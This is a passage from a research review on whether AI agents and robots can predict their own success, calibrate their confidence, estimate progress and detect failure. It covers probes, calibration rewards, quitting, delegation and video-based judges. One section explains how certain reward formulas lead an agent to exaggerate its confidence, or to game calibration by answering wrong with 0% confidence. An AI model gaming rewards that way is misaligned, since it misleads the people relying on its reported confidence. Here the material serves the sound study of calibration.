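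Agreement between runs did not predict success when the agent was consistently wrong. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing one failed run with another, and AUROC fell to 0.34. Self-reports did poorly in the airline domain, where the AUROC of P(True) was below 0.5 for three of the five models.

Li and colleagues compared their research agents' stated confidence with token probabilities from the same runs. The agents' final stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.85, and stated confidence beat all four token-probability measures in each of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A trained classifier that combined stated confidence with the token measures didn't improve on stated confidence alone at any point in the run. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also compared stated confidence with agreement between eight attempts. Stated confidence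 from a single run did better on both web-browsing benchmarks and worse on Humanity's Last Exam.

HTC, unlike stated confidence, was trained on labeled runs, which may explain why it did better than stated confidence even though that seems to conflict with these results. On the three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues reported both, the average token probability in the last step, which needs no training, did about as well as stated confidence. For a user without labeled runs, asking the agent for its confidence at the end is therefore a reasonable default, especially with a strong model.

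### Predicting success before the first word

Before a model writes anything, its activations already contain some information about whether it will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained probes on activations at the end of a question. For the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe predicted which math questions the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.84. A classifier based only on which words the question contained scored 0.64, and one based only on the question's length scored 0.61. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar finding for a 4-billion-parameter model on 444 programming tasks.

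The gap was smaller for coding questions. On two small Qwen coding models, the probes scored 0.90 to 0.91 and the word classifier scored 0.84 to 0.86, so most of the prediction didn't require looking inside the model. These were also single questions rather than agent runs. In the closest equivalent for agents, Ruan and colleagues predicted failure from activations in the first round of a run and used the predictions to abort runs.

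Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the activations reflect how hard a problem is for the model or for people. They used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes predicted these ratings more accurately (rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). Even so, probes trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the difficulty ratings did.

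Longer reasoning made success harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B switched from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's average AUROC across three math benchmarks fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was still present in a more complicated form. A model that reasons for thousands of words can also reach or abandon the right answer along the way, which can't be seen in activations at the start.

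Probes often lost accuracy on new kinds of question. At high effort, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.86 on other MATH problems, while one trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, scored only 0.66 on MATH. Scores on the AIME competition fell as low as 0.21, but the test had only 30 questions and the model got just two wrong. Each model also needs its own probe, because the same position in another network's activations has a different meaning.

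### Task difficulty and run length

A predictor can score well without learning anything about the individual attempt. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first bug a 90% chance of success and every attempt at the second a 10% chance. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 among attempts at the same bug, because they all receive the same estimate.

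AUROC compares pairs of successful and failed runs, and in large benchmarks nearly all of these pairs come from different tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied 80,036 runs by coding agents built on Llama models. A predictor based only on how often each model failed at each task scored 0.945. A classifier given the first five turns of a run scored 0.69 overall, but only 0.54 when comparing a model's successful and failed attempts at the same task. With 20 turns, it scored 0.75 overall and 0.65 within a task. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the score within a task stayed at 0.50 through the first 20 turns.

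They also trained activation probes on runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), which include ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. Early in a run, the monitors they tested, including these probes, scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. The probe test could reliably detect only scores above about 0.55, so it may have missed a weak signal.

This doesn't directly contradict the results for HTC and the action probe, which used complete runs. But in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, each model attempted each task only once, so we can't tell how much of the probe's performance came from recognizing hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that signals within a task were stronger for weaker agents, which is another reason to be cautious about extending results from small models to better ones.

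Run length can also mislead a monitor. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on three of its four sets of tasks, all except BFCL. But length partly reflects difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) studied 19 coding agents, all of which took more steps on harder tasks. When it compared different agents on the same task, those that took more steps tended to succeed more often. A monitor trained to treat long runs as a sign of failure might therefore penalize a more capable agent for being thorough.

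HTC also relies on length. On pooled data from seven benchmarks, its five structure features alone reached an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 features. The 0.843 is higher than HTC's score on any single benchmark, so some of it probably comes from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones.

Some features that appear to measure confidence also depend on length. One of the features HTC's models relied on most is an entropy value that measures how evenly confidence is spread over the tokens in a step, so it grows with the number of tokens. If all 100 tokens in a step have 100% confidence, the value is 4.61. It falls only to 4.55 if half of them drop to 50%, but rises to 5.30 if the step doubles to 200 tokens, all still at 100%.

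Knowing a task's difficulty is still useful. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each math question to one of five combinations of model and reasoning effort. On MATH, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost. But an engineer can't use difficulty to decide which of two patches for the same bug to trust. In a set of 6,727 runs by 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted each outcome from the same model's other attempts at the task, with an AUROC of 0.894. Adding features from the run's complete record raised this only to 0.923.

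## Can agents be trained to know when they will fail?

The probes and classifiers in the previous section check for signs of failure without changing the agent. Developers can also train the agent to state an accurate probability of success, stop at a better moment, or decline tasks beyond its ability. In experiments with small models, such training has produced large improvements in these skills, often with little reduction in the number of tasks solved. Most of the improvement seems to come from recognizing hard tasks. There is much less evidence that training helps an agent notice that a particular attempt is going wrong.

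### Why honest probabilities earn the most reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the agent has no reason to report doubt. Developers can change this by asking the agent for its confidence *c* as well and giving a Brier reward, which is 1 minus the squared difference between *c* and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong). The Brier score is proper, which means that the agent's average reward is highest when *c* equals the real chance of success, *p*.

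Some similar-looking rewards encourage an agent to exaggerate its confidence. One example is 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, where *c* is the agent's stated chance of success and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the real chance is 70%, the agent can expect a reward of 0.58 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%.

A model rewarded only for calibration could also get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the squared error of the confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score is also proper,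 but using it instead of the squared error can fail to prevent the deliberately wrong answer because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would earn zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0%. On six other question sets, its ECE was still high at 0.21, but the ordinarily trained model's was 0.46. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA to 0.34, so changing the reward helped far more than changing the prompt.

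*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) extends calibration rewards to agents that use tools. It found that evidence-gathering tools made agents overconfident, while verification tools gave them firmer feedback. Its reward reduced calibration error while keeping task performance competitive. But like the rewards it extends, it scores confidence in the current answer, whereas an agent midway through a long run has to predict how the run will end.

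### How repeated attempts supply the labels

Hathidara used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train agents to predict whether they would succeed. In this form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that the run would succeed. Once the run ended, its outcome became the label for all its steps. In a failed run, stating 20% confidence at a step gave a Brier reward of 0.96, while stating 80% gave 0.36.

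Suppose two of six attempts at a task succeed. The agent sees the same thing at the start of all six, so it gets the most reward by starting each one with a confidence of one third. As the attempts diverge, its confidence can differ between them. The labels require no extra attempts because GRPO already needs several per task. *StopLoss* (2026) also uses final outcomes, but to train a separate monitor instead of the agent.

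### What training achieved

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded runs in ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. The recordings contained only one run per game, so the labels came from each run's own outcome. The table shows how well different signals separated steps of successful runs from steps of failed ones, measured by AUROC.

| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length | Token entropy before training |
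|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.741 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.806 |

After training, the most confident tenth of steps belonged to successful runs about 4.3 times as often as the average step, up from between 1.1 and 1.6 times. As noted earlier, step number and output length alone predicted success better than the trained confidence in two environments. But after Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that those two measures could explain, the rest still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81 in the three environments, compared with roughly chance before training, so the agent had learned something besides its position in the run. The training may not have been worth the effort, because the untrained model's token entropy was already a better signal in ALFWorld and nearly as good in the other two.

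The choice of reward formula made little difference to AUROC. On WebShop, training with each of six formulas, including the absolute-error reward that encourages exaggeration, gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without a calibration reward. But AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so this comparison would not reveal exaggerated probabilities.

Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, using four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed 18.9 to 20.3% of its tasks, compared with 20.1% before training, so calibration improved with almost no loss in task success.

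Much of the fall in ECE came from the agents learning that success was rare. Their average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs. Failed runs last longer, so this figure is lower than the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always stated this base rate would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.04 to 0.05, about the same as the trained agents' scores. The first three steps of each run give better evidence that the agents learned to tell which runs would succeed. Among the tenth of these steps where the agents were most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

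### Difficulty, position and foresight

An agent can be more confident in the steps of successful runs because the task is easy, because of where the steps fall in the run, or because it can tell that this attempt is going well. Only the last reason involves predicting how the particular attempt will turn out.

Suppose an agent tries an easy task four times and succeeds three times, then tries a hard task four times and succeeds once. Successful attempts end after two steps and failed ones after four. One predictor uses only which task is easier. Another uses only the step number and lowers its confidence at every step. A third correctly predicts the outcome of each attempt. Their AUROC depends on which steps we compare.

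| Steps compared | Knows the task | Knows the step number | Foresees the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful step with any failed step | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Steps from the same task | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Steps from the same task at the same position | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first two predictors look useful when all the steps are pooled, although neither uses any information about how an individual attempt is going. Hathidara made the same comparisons for the live ALFWorld agent.

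| Comparison | Before training | After training, four rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| All tasks, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Average confidence per task, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Same task and position, whole run | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

The untrained agent could already rank tasks by difficulty after some feedback from the environment. But at the first step of every task, it put its chance of success at exactly 50% in a test without random sampling. After training, it could rank tasks from the first step. Hathidara had decided in advance that the main test would be the same-task comparison over the first three steps, and none of the four rewards passed it. The test could have missed a small improvement, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and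 failures before and after training.

The training method may explain this result. When all six attempts at a task fail, the agent can learn only to lower its confidence throughout that task, starting with the first step. It can learn how a failing attempt differs from a successful one only from groups of attempts with mixed outcomes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe a monitor, FailFast–RestartSmart, whose training deliberately pairs successful and failed attempts at the same task, the kind of contrast Hathidara says is needed.

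In TextWorld, the agent got better at predicting early in a run which attempts at a task would succeed. Its AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07 on tasks with mixed outcomes both before and after training. The share of games it won also rose, from 14.6% to 26.2%. But the trained agent's same-task AUROC over those steps was only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, and an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format scored 0.52. It is therefore unclear whether the calibration reward caused the better predictions.

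### Learning when enough information has been gathered

An agent that gathers information has to judge when another question is no longer worth asking. If developers train it on examples of good stopping points, it may learn only that long conversations tend to end. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) address this by training the agent on pairs of nearly identical conversations, one where stopping is right and one where it isn't.

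The main test was medical diagnosis, with one model asking questions and another playing the patient. After each answer, a diagnostic model tried 50 times to name the illness, and its success rate showed how much the conversation had revealed. The researchers looked for a question that raised this rate by at least 50 percentage points, then replaced it with a less useful one that kept the rate below 30%. The original conversation became an example of when to stop, and the altered one an example of when to continue. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the pairs and reasons.

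When the trained model chose when to stop asking questions, it made more correct diagnoses than when it asked a fixed number, with the same number of questions on average. It still had a smaller advantage on dermatology cases, which were not in its training data. On those cases, both the untrained model and one trained on ordinary examples did worse than asking a fixed number of questions. The model trained on ordinary examples had learned to stop as conversations grew longer, regardless of their content. On competition math, the method solved more problems with less reasoning.

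It is less clear that the written reasons help. On new pairs of conversations, the model trained without them made the right decision 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the full method and 57% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasons produce internal representations that generalize better, but their evidence comes from a classifier tested on about 30 conversations. They also removed conversations in which the diagnostic model never reached a 10% success rate, so the test measures whether a model knows when it has enough information, but not whether it knows when to give up.

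### Learning to abandon a hopeless attempt

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained models to give up on Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A correct answer earned 1 point, admitting failure earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 1, so a model scores higher on average by admitting failure when its chance of being right is below 50%.

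This reward, one of those for honest admission described earlier, did not help the 8-billion-parameter model on its own. The model almost never admitted failure during training, so it had no chance to learn that doing so led to a higher reward. Guan and colleagues therefore replaced the wrong answer in each failed attempt with an admission of failure and a summary of what the model had tried. They included this version in the training with a reward of 0.

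| Model and puzzle | Unsolved puzzles given a wrong answer | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, Countdown | 65.5% → 7.0% | 59.7% → 61.0% |
| 14B, Countdown | 78.6% → 1.0% | 63.3% → 67.3% |
| 8B, Sudoku | 89.4% → 43.0% | 46.9% → 46.3% |
| 14B, Sudoku | 80.5% → 36.0% | 50.8% → 44.9% |

The models had not trained on Sudoku, and the larger one gave up on some puzzles it could have solved. On Countdown, the smaller model succeeded less often than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate to 64.1%. On two other benchmarks, the smaller model lost 0.8 and 1.5 points of accuracy and wrote 16% and 25% less. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers and valid refusals did much worse, refusing more than 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solving none.

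Anyone can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic, and a completed Sudoku grid is almost as easy. These results therefore show that training can make a model admit failures it can detect. They are weaker evidence about failures that are harder to detect, such as a software patch that looks correct but isn't.

### Learning which tasks to accept

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide before starting a problem whether to solve it or delegate it. They labeled each problem based on five attempts at it. A math problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. The math standard is lenient for a user who gets only one attempt.

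The researchers compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded decisions that matched the label, with supervised fine-tuning on the labels. They scored the decisions with macro F1, which weights the two choices equally, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and has a perfect score of 1. Across six models, reinforcement learning raised macro F1 from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 on math and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 on science.

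Reinforcement learning also preserved the models' ability to solve problems, at 101% of the original level on math and 102% on science. Fine-tuning on the bare labels reduced it to an average of 34% on math and 20% on science, probably because the models had learned to respond to a problem with a one-word decision. Fine-tuning with written explanations reduced it less, to between 83% and 91%.

A model could predict its own failures well by recognizing which benchmark a problem came from, since school-level problems are much easier than competition ones. Yang and colleagues tested for this by shuffling each model's decisions among the problems within each math benchmark. The shuffling lowered macro F1 by only 3 to 10 points, so much of the score came from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones.

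Some of what remains appears to be knowledge of the model's own ability. Yang and colleagues compared the decisions of two Qwen models on 722 programming problems, a kind of task absent from the training, with the results of an unrelated model, OLMoE. The decisions correlated with each Qwen model's own success rate even after the researchers accounted for OLMoE's (partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32). The correlation with OLMoE's success rate, after accounting for the Qwen model's own, was only 0.04 to 0.09. The trained decisions also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that delegated the same number of problems, picking those OLMoE failed most often. That rule used 32 attempts per problem, while the Qwen models had only read the question.

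## Can an agent tell how far along a task it is?

A person supervising a long job often asks how far along it is, not how likely it is to succeed. The share of a task that an agent has done, its chance of finishing, and the amount of work left are three different things. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. If an agent places nine of ten boxes and then pushes the last one into an unmarked corner, the task is 90% complete, but the agent is certain to fail because it can't get the box out. One move earlier, the task was also 90% complete, but the agent might have been three moves from finishing and almost certain to succeed. If the last box were at the far end of a maze, the final 10% could take more moves than the first 90%.

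### Counting subgoals

The simplest way to measure progress is to divide a task into subgoals and count how many the agent has reached. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for nine kinds of task, including games, web browsing and household chores. In one chore, opening the fridge, taking the egg, cleaning it and putting it in the microwave each count for 25%. The scores had correlations above 0.95 with human ratings of progress. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) uses the same idea but has a language model judge which subgoals the agent reached, which reduces the need for a custom checker for each set of tasks.

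Agents often made a lot of progress on a task and still failed it. GPT-4's average progress in *AgentBoard* was 70.0%, but it completed only 47.9% of the tasks. In WebShop, GPT-4 and the much weaker Vicuna-13B made similar progress (76.5% and 73.3%), yet GPT-4 completed 39.0% of the tasks and Vicuna 21.9%. The score also can't fall, because it records the highest progress the agent has reached. An agent that cleans the egg and then puts it back in the fridge still scores 75%.

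### Running continuations from a midpoint

Subgoals show what an agent has done so far. To estimate its chance of success from there, researchers can restart it several times from the same point and count how many runs succeed. If six of eight runs succeed when restarted after one step, but only two of eight succeed when restarted after the next, the chance of success has fallen from about 75% to 25%, so the second step was probably a mistake.

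Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, call the chance of success after a step its "promise" and the change in that chance from the previous step its "progress". Progress in this sense is not the share of the task done. For example, a web agent that has to log in before posting a comment raises its chance of success by opening the login page, even though this takes it away from the page where the comment will go.

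Continuations take a lot of compute, since running eight from each step of a 20-step run means 160 partial runs. They are also impractical when nobody can undo the agent's actions, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out. Some earlier methods also gave a step full marks if any continuation succeeded. That label shows success is still possible from the step, but it is the same whether one continuation in eight succeeds or all eight do.

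AgentPRM learns from complete runs instead of continuations, adjusting its estimate at each step to fit its estimates for later steps and the final outcome. Xi and colleagues used it to choose among candidate actions for a 3-billion-parameter agent. In the largest search they tried, the agent scored 76.0 in WebShop, compared with 54.5 when it used a model that scored only promise. In BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions, the scores were almost equal (89.8 and 89.1).

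### Predicting the remaining budget

An agent that knows how much work remains can ask for more time or give up before its budget runs out. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in five models by recording complete runs, then showing each model partial records of its own runs and asking how much more it would need to use. The model could give a range or say the task was impossible within the budget. The budget was a number of tokens in Sokoban, SWE-bench and a question-answering task called Search-R1. In a simulated warehouse, it was a combination of money, time and storage space.

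The models that solved the most tasks did not always make the best forecasts. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most tasks (71.9%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at predicting whether a run would succeed, and GPT-5.2 Instant's predicted ranges most often contained the true remaining cost (44.3% of the time). Lin and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the poor forecasts.

*A lack of ability.* They trained Qwen2.5-7B to make forecasts in Sokoban. Supervised training raised its accuracy at predicting feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%, which they interpret as a sign that the model already had the ability. Accuracy alone is weak evidence for this, because a model can score well by always answering "impossible". That answer would have been right for about 93% of the runs by the much larger Qwen3-235B, which solved only 7% of its Sokoban puzzles. Forecasting the cost was harder.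 After further reinforcement learning, 47% of the model's predicted ranges contained the true cost, up from 10.5%. Training on wider ranges raised this above 90%, but their midpoints were then typically off by 170%.

When a range missed the true cost, it was more often too low than too high. This held for all 20 combinations of model and environment, at every stage of the run. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones.

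*Failure to use new evidence.* The forecasts changed during a run but did not always improve. Lin and colleagues scored feasibility forecasts with macro F1, the measure used earlier for decisions to accept or delegate tasks. Gemini's score in Sokoban was 40.0% for first-turn forecasts and 61.9% over all turns, while Qwen3-235B's score on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%.

In runs that failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their forecasts became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth of the run. Part of this delay may come from the scoring, which treats a run that eventually failed as impossible from the start. An agent with a 60% chance of success halfway through is right to rate the task feasible, even if it later fails.

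The forecasts were still good enough to save computation. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model's forecast was "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | "Impossible" forecasts during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
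| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Stopping would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The last column counts individual forecasts, and a long run has many chances to produce a false one. Savings were largest in the warehouse and on SWE-bench, and close to zero on Search-R1, where most runs were too short to cut. They would also be smaller in live use, because the calculation leaves out the computation needed to produce a forecast at every turn.

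### Why progress in videos always seems to rise

Robots rarely have a list of subgoals that a program can check, so researchers often train models to estimate progress from videos of people or robots doing a task well. They usually label each frame with the share of the video that has passed. In a 40-second demonstration, the frame at 10 seconds gets 25% and the frame at 20 seconds gets 50%, even if the robot stood still in between. Under this labeling, the work remaining is always 100% minus the share done, and the labels don't reflect the chance of success because every demonstration succeeds.

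Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, found a similar problem in models that had no training on such labels. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model (one that gives written answers to questions about images), to estimate progress in each frame of a robot video. When the frames were in order, the estimates rose steadily whatever the robot did. The model could produce a plausible answer from the order alone.

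Generative Value Learning (GVL), a method from Ma and colleagues, shuffles the frames of a video. The model sees the first frame as a reference, because many videos would look equally plausible backward, and estimates the progress in each of the others from its content. To score the estimates, they introduced value-order correlation, which compares the ranking of the estimates with the true order of the frames. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they are reversed.

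The average correlation was 0.74 on one large set of robot demonstrations, compared with −0.08 when the model was given each frame separately. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress, the median was only 0.12, rising to 0.37 when the model was also given one worked example. The model recovered the order less accurately in failed runs, which often contain repeated or irregular movements. In simulated tasks where about half the runs succeeded, counting a run as successful if its correlation was above 0.5 was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the run had succeeded. Without shuffling, successful and failed runs received much the same scores.

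In *OpenGVL*, Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models and found that commercial models still relied too heavily on frame order when it was available. With shuffled frames and no examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 on a door-opening dataset but 0.41 on a set of tasks with a Franka robot arm. Open models reached roughly 60 to 70% of the best commercial scores. On two electronics assembly tasks that required sub-millimeter precision, models given no examples did no better than chance.

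Budzianowski and colleagues also used the method to check public robot data, where it picked out the one abnormal episode among 150. Some datasets scored badly because the camera view was blocked or the instructions were unclear, so a low score doesn't always mean the robot failed.

### Judging progress from one image

GVL uses many frames of a run, but Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, tested whether models could judge progress from a single image. They gave 14 models a demonstration of a robot task, as images or written steps, and one image from the middle of an attempt. The models had to estimate the percentage complete or indicate that the image didn't match the demonstration.

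Most models did poorly. Many gave almost every image the same score, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, or chose from a few round values. Changing the camera angle reduced Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rank correlation with true progress from 0.84 to 0.51, though GPT-5's stayed at 0.89. When the image didn't match the demonstration, most models gave a percentage anyway.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find the closest step in the demonstration and judge whether the image came before or after it. They first trained it on 25,000 examples with written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on another 20,000.

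| Model | Error, image demonstration | Rank correlation, image demonstration | Error, written demonstration | Rank correlation, written demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 0.89 | 23.6 | 0.56 |
| Same 3B model before training | 32.2 | 0.33 | 45.9 | 0.08 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 13.8 | 0.90 | 21.2 | 0.64 |

Prompting models to follow the same two stages without training them helped some large ones a little and often made small ones worse. Training also taught ProgressLM to recognize mismatched images, but the model wrongly rejected 8.5% of valid images when the demonstration was visual, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5. Written demonstrations were harder because they don't show the state of the scene. For example, a robot may touch a pot's lid both before and after removing a pumpkin, and the model has to work out from the steps in between which moment the image shows.

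### Keeping a record of completed steps

A single image can't show everything that happened earlier in a task, and rereading the whole video gets slower as the run continues. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes R²VLM, a model that keeps a written list of completed and pending steps. Every few seconds it reads its previous list and a short new clip, updates the list, and calculates progress from the share of steps completed. Its response time stays constant however long the video is. The model can also split, merge or reorder steps if the task unfolds differently from its plan.

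The researchers also trained the model on videos in which only the first part matched the task description. If a video showed the first two of four steps and then something else, the correct progress estimate stayed at 50%. This prevented the model from treating all activity as progress.

On simulated household chores from the ALFRED dataset, R²VLM's estimates were off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 18.4 for GPT-5. Much of this advantage came from training on the same kind of data, since a version of GVL trained for the comparison was off by only 6.2 points. On Ego4D, a collection of real first-person videos, R²VLM was off by 19.3 points and GPT-5 by 25.0. People do everyday tasks in more varied ways than ALFRED's scripted demonstrations show.

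### When progress goes backward

R²VLM learned from demonstrations in which completed steps stayed completed. But a robot that drops a bottle has to pick it up again, so its progress should fall. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 3,156 robot episodes of parcel handling and medicine-bottle storage, 263 of which contained mistakes. They labeled the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong.

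During a mistake, the target for progress falls about as fast as it had been rising. After the mistake, it rises more steeply to reach the stage's final value on time. Suppose a stage takes progress from 25% to 50% over 100 frames, and the robot makes a mistake from frame 40 to frame 60. The target rises to 35%, falls to 30%, and then climbs twice as fast as before to reach 50%. The size of the fall therefore depends mainly on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes.

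The REMORA model carries a compact visual memory from frame to frame and assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. This helps when two stages look alike. If an image could show either 20% or 70% progress, averaging would give 45%, which fits neither stage. REMORA instead picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate.

On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test episodes contained mistakes, this choice gave an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for taking the middle of the distribution. SARM, an earlier model trained on the same targets, had an error of 3.5 points and ranked the frames slightly better (a correlation of 0.98 compared with 0.96), but REMORA's estimates were much steadier from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues compared the rankings with their own targets because value-order correlation would penalize a model for correctly lowering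 its estimate after a mistake.

Every episode in the dataset ended in success, including those with mistakes. The data therefore contained no setbacks from which the robot failed to recover, and REMORA could give the same 30% estimate for a run that is about to recover and for one that cannot recover. A monitor that uses falling progress as an alarm would also need examples of failed runs.

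## How do robots detect success and failure?

A software agent can often check its work by querying a database or running a test, but a robot usually has to look. When it puts a cup on a shelf, there is no updated record to check, and its own arm may block the camera's view. Unlike a deleted file, which a coding agent can restore from a backup, spilled coffee can't be put back in the cup, so the robot has to detect the problem while its arm is still moving to prevent the spill.

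Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are vision-language models trained further on robot data. VLAs output movements in short sequences called action chunks. For example, the VLA π0 can predict 50 movements, have the robot execute the first five, and then predict another 50 from a new observation. According to *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, these models succeed at up to 80 to 90% of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of new ones.

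### Judging the result from video

To check whether a robot completed a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, researchers often show a recording of the attempt to a vision-language model. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognizes. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77.

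The five models built specifically to detect robot failures scored only 0.50 to 0.63. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five specialist models with the general models they came from, and all five specialists did worse at the task.

The models judged well when success depended on which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on physical contact. None exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where a peg might stop just short of its final position. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by about 2 points.

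Newer models do better on at least some recordings. Chen (2026) reports in *RoboJev* that GPT-6 Astra judged 268 attempts by SO-101 robot arms with a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, although it saw only four frames of each. Chen's own model, also called RoboJev, scored 95.2% with ten frames and extra camera views. It had trained on other recordings from the same setting, and the difference between the two scores could be due to chance.

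On 459 attempts from labs and robot setups that weren't in its robot training, RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it was based on. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.032 to 0.148, so a user in a new lab couldn't rely on its probabilities as given. Its AUROC in the new settings fell from 0.89 to 0.78 when it saw only the final frame, which shows that even a question about the end result can require seeing how the robot got there.

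A video doesn't always show whether a robot succeeded. A person labeled 200 public robot videos for Chen's study and found 65 too ambiguous to count as a success or a failure. RoboJev and three commercial models were right on 93 to 94% of the other 135, but that figure leaves out the hardest third of the videos.

### When robots learn from the judge

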